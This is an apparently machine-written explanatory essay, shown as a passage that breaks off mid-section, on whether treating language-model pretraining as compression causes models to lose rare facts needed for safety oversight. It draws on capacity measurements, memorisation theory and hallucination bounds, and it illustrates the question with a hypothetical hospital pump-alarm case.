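# Do Compression Objectives Erase the Rare Facts That Safety Oversight Depends On?

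## What does it mean to say that a language model compresses its training data?

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In pretraining, developers train it on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. According to information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, predicting text well is equivalent to encoding it in few bits, so it is fair to describe pretraining as compression.

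The idea that a language model compresses its training data has raised a worry about safety. Compression saves space by exploiting what is common, but a warning of danger may appear only once. The trained model might therefore lack facts needed by people whose job is to notice danger, such as those who review accidents or oversee AI systems. How much of this argument holds depends a good deal on what "compress" means.

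### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a text runs "the alarm stays silent when the battery is", and the next token is "low". If the model gave "low" a probability of p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024, or 1/2¹⁰, takes 10. *tufazip* (He, 2026) points out that doubling the probability of the right token saves one bit. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their bits add. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/1,024 take 1 + 3 + 10 = 14 bits, or about 4.7 each. That average, taken over the whole training text, is the cross-entropy loss that pretraining reduces. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) calls it the average surprisal.

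Arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress text into an actual file of bits. It divides the numbers between 0 and 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each token a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice of the token that actually occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and continues to the end of the text. The file stores a binary number that identifies the final slice. Likely tokens leave wide slices, which need few digits, and each halving of the width adds about one binary digit. Anyone with the same model can reconstruct the slices and recover the text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with the four letters "AIXI". The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the first slice runs from 0 to 0.45. The letter I narrows the slice to between 0.09 and 0.36, and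 the whole word is encoded in seven binary digits.

The length of such a file is within a bit or two of the model's total loss on the tokens, measured in bits. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the file's length, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that developers already train language models on a "maximum-compression objective". Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, has since formalised this link by proving that any next-token predictor can be turned into a compressor that keeps texts in their original order, and any such compressor into a predictor, with an additive gap of at most 2 in the error. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also describes the process at the root of modern AI as "training a compressor" in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

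The compression objective concerns how a model learns. It is separate from *model compression*, which means shrinking a model after training, for instance by rounding its weights. The equivalence between prediction and compression covers only pretraining. Developers train chatbots further on human ratings and other rewards, and those stages won't necessarily keep or drop the same information.

### What the weights keep and what they leave out

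A compression method is lossless if the restored file matches the original exactly, as with zip files, and lossy if the restored file only approximates the original, as with JPEG photographs.

Lossy compression can introduce errors that are hard to notice. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, describes a German construction company whose Xerox photocopier altered a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the copier's software stored one image for any patches that looked similar enough, including the three labels. People would have been wary of a blurry copy, but this one was perfectly readable. Chiang, a science fiction writer, thought ChatGPT's false answers were similar, with plausible filler replacing the lost detail.

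Yet arithmetic coding with a language model is lossless, because the text is restored from both the model and the leftover code, the string of bits that arithmetic coding produced with it. On a megabyte of news articles from 2026, too recent for the models to have seen, Greene found that the standard program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text (uncompressed text takes 8). The smallest model in the open Qwen3 family needed 0.80, and a 14-billion-parameter one 0.60. But nobody can decode the file without the weights, and when Greene added those in, the smallest model's figure rose from 0.80 to 4,801. In He's system, the decoder repeats the training as it unpacks the file, which avoids most of that added size because the final weights don't have to be included. The system restores a billion bytes of Wikipedia exactly from 105.39 megabytes.

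With a chatbot, by contrast, the developer keeps the weights after pretraining but has no use for the leftover code, which nobody writes out in ordinary training. Without that code, the compression is lossy. If the finished model gives a sentence from its training data a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, restoring that sentence in that context takes 60 bits that the weights do not supply. Information the model did not absorb can be recovered only if somebody still has the document.

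By a crude estimate, the leftover code is thirty or more times the size of the weights. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of weights per token. Greene's figure of 0.60 bits per byte for the news articles is roughly two or three bits per token. The estimate is crude because the two figures come from different models and different texts.

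Losing most of those bits probably harms nobody. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply to Chiang on the blog Computational Complexity, compares training to making orange juice concentrate. In this analogy, a Wikipedia article is one of many equally good articles people could have written on the topic, and training removes the accidents of wording as a factory removes water. A commenter objected that if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the text and not its exact words, then ChatGPT *is* trying to recreate it, and Chiang's analogy stands.

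The two sides disagree about what counts as the original, and overseers need to be clear about this difference. "The alarm stays silent when the battery is low" and "a low battery disables the alarm" carry the same warning. A model can lose track of which wording it saw and still keep the warning, but not if it loses the word "silent". Counting the lost bits does not distinguish these two cases. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts both kinds of loss in the residual, the part of the data that stays out of the model. The residual includes unpredictable noise as well as facts beyond the model's capacity, which is the number of bits its weights can hold.

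*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) treats training as lossy compression, in which a model retains only the information that serves its objective. It compares this to MP3 files, which leave out frequencies that people mostly cannot hear. But the engineers behind MP3 studied human hearing and chose what to drop, whereas pretraining only minimizes the average number of bits needed to encode each token. That average gives a token about a faulty alarm the same weight as a token about a football score.

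### The long tail

People write about most topics only rarely. Zipf's law describes the usual pattern for words, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

The same rule can be applied to facts. In a hypothetical text with 1,000 different facts, the most common might appear 1,000 times. The second would then appear 500 times, the tenth 100 times and the hundredth 10 times. If counts are rounded down, each fact from the 501st onwards appears once. The text contains 7,069 mentions in total. The ten most common facts account for 2,927 of them, or 41%. The 500 facts that appear once are half of all the facts but account for 7% of the mentions.

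Those 500 are *singletons*, and the number of times a fact appears in training is its *exposure count*. The long tail is all the facts with low counts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes rare entities, niche expertise, small languages and poorly digitised history in it, and acknowledges that researchers have not settled on one definition. Part of the difficulty is that facts, unlike words, have no fixed boundaries. The fact that one make of pump failed in one particular way may be a singleton, while "alarms can fail when batteries run down" may appear thousands of times. A model could miss the first fact and still have good reason to take the danger seriously.

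Average loss barely reflects how well a model predicts rare facts. In the example, reducing the loss on one singleton by 10 bits lowers the average loss per mention by 0.0014 bits, while the same improvement on the most common fact lowers it by 1.4 bits. This also limits what developers' published loss figures can show. Pachocki wants companies to compare models by perplexity, which is cross-entropy on another scale, and to let it inform shared safety standards. OpenAI has released its own record for 13 models, measured on a held-out sample of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Because this measure is an average, it can fall that quickly whether or not any particular singleton has become easier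 to predict.

### Ten thousand incident reports

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at a hospital regulator has to review 10,000 incident reports, ten of which are serious. One of the ten is a dull account of a delayed treatment, except for a sentence in the middle stating that a pump's alarm stays silent when its battery is low. The reviewer has a language model to help, and the model could fail in two ways.

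In one example, the reviewer has already spotted the sentence and asks whether anything like this has hurt someone before. The same fault led to a death years ago, and the training data includes a single short web notice about it. The model replies that it has no such case, or it makes up a different one.

In the other case, the reviewer has not read the reports. The reviewer gives them to the model in batches and asks it to list the hazards, and the list omits the pump. The sentence about the pump was in the prompt word for word, so this is a summarising error. Remembering the earlier accident might have helped the model recognise that the sentence mattered, but forgetting the accident does not explain why the model left out a plainly stated fault.

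Patel calculated that Llama 3 has 0.07 bits of weights per training token but sets aside about 320 kilobytes of working storage for each token in its prompt, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy described the weights as holding a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the prompt to working memory. The ratio overstates the difference because the 320 kilobytes measures storage space rather than information (picking one token out of Llama 3's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits). Still, the model has the full pump sentence available while it writes the list, though it may leave it out.

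### The worry as a chain of premises

Spelled out, the argument that compression endangers oversight needs all of the following.

1. The compression objective gives a model little reason to store a fact with a low exposure count.
2. Models therefore fail to learn such facts, or learn them too weakly to produce them when asked.
3. Developers wear away what rare knowledge remains, through model compression and by training new models on the output of older ones.
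4. Models also favour the common over the rare when they read, and so pass over a lone warning in the documents in front of them.
5. The warnings that overseers need are mostly rare in this sense.
6. Overseers lean on models so heavily that a warning the model misses reaches them by no other route.

If all six claims hold, dangers that somebody once wrote down will go unnoticed. But some of the claims could be true and others false. The claim about reading, in particular, needs its own evidence. It does not follow from the claims about storage, since a model whose weights don't store a fact can still copy it correctly from the prompt.

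There are roughly three views on this. One is that the objective itself drops rare facts. Badhe and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the objective, arguing that frequent facts dominate the training signal and that updates from common material overwrite what little a rare fact contributes. On this view, the notice about the earlier death left no lasting trace in the model, so no prompt can retrieve it.

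Others think that current models store a great many rare facts but fail to recall them. Badhe and colleagues also allow for this, because the usual methods of generating text cut off low-probability tokens, which may include the right answer to an obscure question. Whether a fact is missing from the weights or just hard to recall matters to the reviewer, because a stored fact might still come out in response to a better question or after the model has spent longer on it.

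The last camp doubts that stored knowledge matters much when the evidence can go into the prompt. Karpathy observes that a model answers questions about a book far better with the chapter in front of it, and he would like to remove much of the knowledge from models and keep a "cognitive core" that reasons. Chiang ends his pessimistic essay about ChatGPT with a similar point, asking what use a blurry copy is to people who still have the original. A model given the old accident notice along with the new report doesn't need to remember the notice. But somebody has to find it first, and a reviewer who has never heard of a silent alarm has no particular reason to search for a notice about one.

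## Does the training objective give a model reason to drop rare facts?

Storing a fact lowers the average loss, however rare the fact is, so the training objective favours storing it as long as the model has spare capacity. It favours leaving the fact out only when something more common needs the same capacity. Whether the objective gives a model reason to drop rare facts therefore depends on how much storing them lowers the loss, and on whether models are short of capacity.

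### What a fact costs and what it saves

Suppose every make of pump has a service number for a silent alarm, and the manufacturers picked each number at random from 1,024 possibilities. A language model that hasn't stored a pump's number can do no better than give each possibility a probability of 1/1,024, so the number takes 10 bits to encode every time the text mentions it. Storing the number in the weights also takes 10 bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 possibilities, but each mention then takes almost no bits.

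If the number appears n times in the training text, storing it in the weights uses 10 bits once and saves 10n bits, for a net saving of 10(n − 1) bits. This comes to 990 bits for a number that appears 100 times. If the number appears only once, storing it saves nothing, because the same 10 bits are needed in either the weights or the leftover code. The total is in fact slightly larger when the number is stored in the weights, because they also have to record which pump it belongs to.

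Each bit used to store a fact that appears n times saves n bits in encoding the text, so a model with a fixed amount of memory does best to store the most common facts first, until the memory is full. If each of the 1,000 facts in the earlier hypothetical text takes 10 bits to store, a memory of 5,000 bits holds 500 facts, and the 500 left out are exactly those that appear only once. Replacing the 500th fact, which appears twice, with one of these would save 10 bits and lose 20.

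Leaving out a 10-bit fact that appears three times in a trillion training tokens adds 30 bits to the total loss, or 3 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per token, which is too little for a developer to notice on a loss chart. But leaving out ten billion such facts would add 0.3 bits per token, perhaps a tenth of a good model's loss on ordinary text. Developers who want a lower loss therefore have a reason to build models that learn rare facts.

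### Facts in order of frequency

Pan and colleagues build this accounting into a theory of what models learn first. They treat training as the writing of a two-part code, made up of a description of the model and the leftover code. The trade-off between the two parts is the subject of the Kolmogorov structure function, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov introduced in 1974:

h_X(α) = min { −log₂ P(X) : K(P) ≤ α }

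Here X is the training text, and P(X) is the probability that a model P gives it. K(P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes P. So h_X(α) is the shortest leftover code that a model of at most α bits can achieve. No algorithm can compute this function exactly, but its general shape is informative.

When α is very small, the best use of the available bits is to encode grammar, which helps with every sentence, so the leftover code shrinks fast. Common facts come next, then rarer ones, and each extra bit in the model saves less than the one before. Eventually an extra bit in the model removes only one bit from the leftover code, and the total stops shrinking. This is true of bits that encode a singleton, and also of bits that encode pure noise, such as whether the writer of a notice chose "silent" or "mute". Minimizing total length therefore doesn't, by itself, give a model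 any more reason to store a warning that somebody wrote down once than to store an arbitrary choice of word.

Pan and colleagues assume that the frequency of the kth most common fact falls off as k⁻ˢ, and work out how an ideal learner with C bits of memory would divide that memory among the facts. The learner stores facts down to a rank proportional to C, with the most common stored most precisely. Facts far below that rank add about as much to the loss as if the learner had never seen them. They estimate that s is between 1.35 and 1.5 for real text, based on how loss falls on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. At s = 1.4, doubling the memory would let the ideal learner store facts about 2.6 times rarer.

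They also trained small models on synthetic biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently gave wrong answers about facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu showed a similar cut-off on PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia subjects of varying popularity, and the cut-off was lower for larger models.

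The figure of 508 is specific to that model and dataset, so it doesn't show that a commercial model would lose any fact that appears 500 times in its training data. In this theory, whether a fact is too rare to keep depends on the size of the memory and what else is competing for it.

### Biographies lost in web text

An experiment by Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, shows how strong that competition can be. They invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its sentences came in a new order and used newly chosen templates, so a model could not rely on memorizing one fixed string. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models of various sizes on the mixture. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence,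 such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right answer.

Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, scored close to zero when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less. Accuracy began to climb only when the share passed 30%. To test whether longer training would help, Gu and colleagues trained a model on a 20% mix for 512 billion tokens, 16 times as long. Accuracy was still near zero, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. For 410-million-parameter models with four times as many people to learn, accuracy rose even more sharply, from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

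The small model probably had room for all of the biographies. Gu and colleagues modelled them on those in an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, where the same five attributes come to about 47 bits per person. If the lists of cities, employers and so on are of similar length, the biographies of 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate a 70-million-parameter model can hold about 140 million bits.

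Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited size with whatever is worth most for the space it takes. A model can use each bit of capacity for web text or for biographies. The first bits used for web text lower the loss a lot, and later bits lower it less as the common patterns run out. Each bit used for biographies lowers the loss by the same amount, because all the people appear equally often. The best allocation therefore gives all capacity to web text until another bit would lower the total loss more if used for biographies. This happens when another bit would lower the web-text loss by less than rp/(1 − r), where r is the biographies' share of the mix and p is the frequency of each fact among them. The switch explains why accuracy jumps instead of rising gradually.

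By the same reasoning, if the loss on web text falls as model size to the power −a, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as size to the power −(a + 1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that varied widely in frequency and made up 1% of the training mix. They predicted a value of 1.283 for a + 1 and measured 1.152. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a roughly similar pattern in three families of open models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a subject appears online.

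Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that the objective drops rare facts. Each biography appeared 3,000 times but made up only about one part in 1.6 million of the training text, and training on the rest moved the weights in other directions. These facts are an extreme case, though, because they don't help predict anything else. A person's employer gives no clue to their birth city, and none of the biographical facts help with the web text. Real documents mix easy facts with hard ones, so Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to be less sharp for them, although they think it still applies to each fact separately.

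Allen-Zhu and Li found a milder version of the same crowding. When they mixed each part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold, even though each of those facts appeared 100 times in training. With 1,000 exposures, it fell only 1.3-fold. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text, much like starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org", cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. The model learned which source was valuable from the text, without being told.

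Gu and colleagues propose two remedies that both raise the frequency of each remaining fact without raising the collection's share of the training data. One is to discard some of the facts. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies learned almost nothing, but when they kept a random quarter of the people, it answered 23.5% of questions about the full set, nearly everything it could have learned from that quarter. Keeping 56.25% raised this to 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

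The other remedy is to restate the facts compactly. Gu and colleagues started with real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added entries with only a name, a birth date and an occupation, while holding the overall share at 10%. The model learned four times as many facts when the short entries amounted to 10% of the original collection's tokens, and 20 times as many when they amounted to 30%.

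Discarding facts at random is a poor way to address worries about losing warnings. Restating facts compactly looks more useful, since the main points of many incident reports would fit on one line giving the device, the fault and the result. But somebody would have to recognise those reports as important before training began.

### A limit that applies to any memory

Suppose that all facts are equally common, so that there is no basis for preferring some of them. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove how many mistakes a learner must then make. There are N possible questions, each with K possible answers, and the right answers are random. The learner sees the answers to M of the questions, compresses what it has seen into at most B bits, and then has to answer questions drawn at random from all N without looking anything up. Its error rate E obeys

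E ≥ (M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The right-hand term covers questions whose answers the learner never saw. It can only guess at those, and a guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The other term covers facts it did see. B/M is the number of bits of memory available per fact, and δ*(B/M) is the lowest error rate that anyone can achieve with that many. Its value comes from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of how much accuracy a code must give up to reach a given size. To keep the error rate on seen facts down to D, the learner needs

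R(D) = log₂ K − h₂(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

bits for each, where h₂(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall (D = 0) takes the full log₂ K bits, and guessing takes none.

With K = 10, perfect recall of a fact takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a 160-bit memory holds about 48 facts. If the same memory has to cover 500 facts, each gets 0.32 bits, and the error rate is at least 65%. A learner that stores 48 facts perfectly and guesses at the other 452 is wrong about 81% of the time. A better method is to prepare 2¹⁶⁰ different lists of 500 answers in advance and store only the number of the list that best matches the truth. That list is right on roughly 174 of the 500 answers, which is the best possible average, but any given answer may be wrong, and the list doesn't show which ones are.

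The bound favors the learner by not requiring the memory to record which questions it has answers to. With N = 5,000, identifying those 48 questions would take about 390 bits, more than twice as many as the answers themselves. This matters to somebody asking about an old accident, because "no such case on record" is useful only if the source can distinguish the cases it has from the ones it lacks.

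*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quantifies that difficulty for a vast set of plausible claims, of which a tiny, random fraction are true. If a model accepts every true claim and retains R bits of information for each, it must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᴿ of the false ones. At 10 bits per fact this is one false claim in 1,024, and at 3 bits it is one in eight. A model short of memory would therefore tend to accept reports of accidents that never happened, unless it became stricter and rejected some real ones too. Xu and colleagues add that general rules take up the same limited memory as isolated facts, so a model can get better at reasoning about pumps in general while retaining less about any one pump.

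Uniform random facts lack much of the structure that makes knowledge manageable. An engineer who knows that a pump's alarm runs off the same battery as its motor can infer that the alarm will fail when the battery does, without memorizing this separately. Wang and colleagues allow for such structure in an extension of their bound, where one stored fact answers several questions. More importantly for rare facts, their learner sees every fact equally often and is tested on each equally often. The bound therefore shows that a full memory must lose something, but not that it loses the rare facts first. Showing that requires unequal frequencies, as in the work of Pan and Gu.

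B also does not translate directly into a number of parameters. Wang and colleagues tested their account by training small sets of weights added to existing models, using the size of each set as a rough stand-in for memory. As they gave the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B more random facts, it got more of them wrong, and a larger set of added weights delayed the decline. This matches the general pattern the theory predicts, though not necessarily the exact curve.

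### How much room do models have?

All of these arguments start to matter when a model's memory is full, so it helps to know how much a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on synthetic biographies, calculated how many bits a model would need to predict the biographies as well as theirs did, and divided by the number of parameters. By this measure, models of various sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures.

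Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured memorisation by how much the trained model could shorten the strings' encoding. The total amount memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised particular examples until they reached capacity, then held less about individual examples and learned more general patterns. Reaching capacity can therefore improve a model's general ability while reducing how much it retains about any one document.

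More recently, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, measured capacity by requiring the model to get every fact right. They argue that earlier work tuned its training too little and stopped it too early to find the true limit. When they left out the table that holds a list of numbers for each token, they found that capacity grew much faster than the number of remaining weights. But in their set-up that table grows with the number of facts, and it made up 99% of the largest model. Counting all the parameters, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

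| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Implied capacity of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures each | 1 | 1 trillion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures each | 2 | 2 trillion bits |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, up to 40,000 exposures each | 2.04–2.19 | 2.0–2.2 trillion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings, trained until memory was full | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits |

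The right-hand column extrapolates by simple multiplication from small models (the largest that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters) to one hundreds of times larger. If the extrapolation holds, a trillion-parameter model could store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks comes to less than 14 billion bits, so the model could hold it more than 140 times over. In the pump example, 2 trillion bits could hold 200 billion service numbers, or 40 billion if each is stored with the pump's name and takes 50 bits.

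The leftover code for the whole training text would still be many times larger than this memory, but most of it presumably encodes wording, and each accident of wording occurs only once. Storing a fact that three people have reported in different words saves three bits for every bit of storage, so an ideal compressor would store the fact before any of the phrasings. By this estimate, an ideally packed model of that size would not need to drop facts that appear several times, unless the web contains far more than tens of billions of repeated facts and patterns. Storing a fact that appears only once would still save only about as many bits as it uses.

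Real models don't seem to store facts so efficiently. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models from many developers 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did little better than older ones of the same size. The gain was about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of what Li would have expected from the pace of progress on reasoning tests. Better training methods have evidently taught small models to reason without giving them many more obscure facts.

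Li takes this as a sign that facts, unlike skills, cannot be compressed into fewer parameters, which is consistent with limited capacity. But if capacity were the only constraint, even a 7-billion-parameter model should have learned all of Wikipedia. The PopQA results indicate that models of about that size still miss many of its less popular subjects, so size must also help in some other way.

### Storage is free, but it may not last

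The two-part accounting also misdescribes training. An ideal compressor counts the bits in its model as well as the leftover code. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, changes each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the loss counts only the leftover code. A file of a trillion weights is the same size whether or not it contains the pump's service number. (Many developers add a penalty on large weights, but it isn't proportional to the bits of information stored.) So when a model has room to spare and makes several passes over its text, storing a singleton saves 10 bits on each later pass, with no offsetting increase in the loss. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, has even argued that accurate prediction can require memorising examples that appear once.

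In a single pass, storing a singleton doesn't help with later text, because the fact never comes up again. An ideal planner would not store it, but gradient descent adjusts the weights after each batch whether or not the same fact will reappear. The adjustment is also largest where the prediction was worst, because the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The push is 0.999 for a service number that the model gave a probability of 1/1,024 and 0.01 for a familiar fact at 99%, so it is about a hundred times as large for the rare fact.

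In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied small networks trained on 32 mathematical tasks at once, some much rarer than others. Even the narrow networks could have learned any one of the tasks by itself. When trained on the mixture, they used their limited width for the most useful features first, where usefulness is how common a task is multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. One can prove that these networks allocate width this way, as in the knapsack problem.

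Huang and colleagues then withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, following each gap with a concentrated dose that kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved at the task after each dose, then lost nearly all of the improvement as training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept enough of it to build on at the next dose. Once a wide network has mastered the common tasks, further training on them changes its weights little, so it doesn't overwrite what the network has learned about the rare one. Badhe and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and the resulting interference falls mostly on the rare ones.

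The same thing happened in language models. Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks, one of which was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. When the examples were rare, only the larger models learned the tasks. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often happened to align with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, which disturbed that direction at random. The updates were almost unrelated to that direction in a 1-billion-parameter model.

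This explains how size could help with rare material even if no model's memory is ever full, and it makes Li's straight line harder to interpret as a simple measure of storage. The small networks also dropped the rare task in a more literal sense than the compression argument implies, because they learned it each time and then lost it. However, each of these tasks had a general rule that a model can piece together from many different examples, and a lone fact has no such rule. The tasks were also not very rare. At one example every ten batches, the rarest would have appeared about 5,000 times in a run of 50,000 steps, whereas the notice about the pump went up on the web once.

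## Can a model learn a fact it has seen only a few times?

A model can learn a fact from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one. In theory, the most accurate learner memorises everything it sees, including examples that appear only once. In practice, whether a model retains a fact to the end of training depends on how often and when the fact appears, and on whether the developers' data filters remove it.

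### Why an accurate learner keeps its singletons

Storing a singleton saves no bits in the two-part accounting, which counts only the training text. But people use models on new text, where the fact may well come up again. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) works out the consequences for classification, where a learner studies labelled examples and then labels new ones from the same source. The examples come from many subpopulations, such as the different species, poses and backgrounds in photographs of birds. The learner can't reliably label members of a subpopulation until it has seen one, and it doesn't know beforehand which subpopulations are common.

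Suppose a hospital's pumps report fault codes, and a model has to learn the cause behind each code. Half of all faults produce one of 500 uncommon codes, each of which appears in one fault in 1,000. The other half produce one of 500,000 very rare codes, each of which appears in one fault in a million. If the model trains on 1,000 faults, on average about 184 of the uncommon codes and about 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once.

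Memorising the 184 uncommon singletons lets the model explain 18.4% of future faults. Memorising the 500 freak ones adds only 0.05%, so the model could safely ignore them if it could tell the two kinds apart. But a code that has appeared once looks the same whether it is uncommon or a freak, so the model has to memorise all 684 to get the benefit of the 184. Doing so lets it explain about 32% of future faults, compared with about 13% if it ignores singletons.

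Feldman proves a general version of this. A learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ for every singleton it gets wrong, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over subpopulations. τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. For the fault codes, τ₁ is about 0.00027, and multiplying it by 684 gives the 18%. Feldman also works through a case with 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

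The result holds only if the data distribution has a long tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, τ₁ is negligible and the learner can ignore singletons. The result also applies only where the singleton is the learner's best evidence. Feldman notes that when one example disagrees with many others from the same subpopulation, the learner does better to treat it as a labelling error. This exception is a problem for safety because a true report that one batch of a very common pump is defective could look just like a mistake among thousands of reports that the pump works.

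In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data, then compared the models that had seen a given image with those that hadn't. For about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, seeing the image raised a model's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, while removing an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but on the classical view that memorising is mere overfitting, removing the memorised images should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. For 1,298 of the 50,000 test images, correct labelling depended heavily on one particular training image.

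### Memorising details that don't matter

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extends Feldman's theory from memorizing labels to memorizing whole examples. One of its tasks is a simplified form of language modelling, in which each subpopulation has its own random string of bits. A training example is the beginning of one of these strings, cut off at a random point and perhaps slightly corrupted. At test time, the learner must predict the next bit after a different cut. A learner that has seen only one example from a subpopulation can't tell which bit it will have to predict, so it has to store nearly the whole example to come close to the best possible accuracy.

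In another of their tasks, a few features define the subpopulation and the rest are random. For example, an incident report might have 100 yes-or-no details, ten of which define the fault. A learner can't tell from one report which ten matter. A second, independent report of the same fault will differ on about 45 of the 90 irrelevant details, so the learner can discard those. After five reports, about six irrelevant details will still match across all of them by chance.

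In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) work out how quickly the amount of irrelevant information that an accurate learner must store falls as it sees more examples. In the task with a few defining features, that amount shrinks roughly fourfold with each extra example. In a version where the examples are points scattered around a centre, it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples. In both cases, the learner must memorise most about the things it has seen least. This is nearly the reverse of the worry that compression removes rare material first.

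These theorems describe what a learner must do to be nearly as accurate as possible, and they place no limit on its memory. A language model's memory may be far more limited. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a model's memory for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up most of the capacity.

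### Errors on facts the model never saw

A better-known result seems to point the other way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that the share of singletons (facts that appear exactly once in the training data) puts a lower bound on a model's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the data are singletons, we should expect a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof doesn't show that the birthdays it gets wrong are the singletons.

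The proof relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a large share of the items in a sample are of kinds that appear only once, there must be many more kinds that haven't appeared. That share is roughly the probability that the next item will be of a new kind. In the fault-code example, 684 of the 1,000 training faults had codes that appeared once, so about 68% of future faults will have codes the model has never seen.

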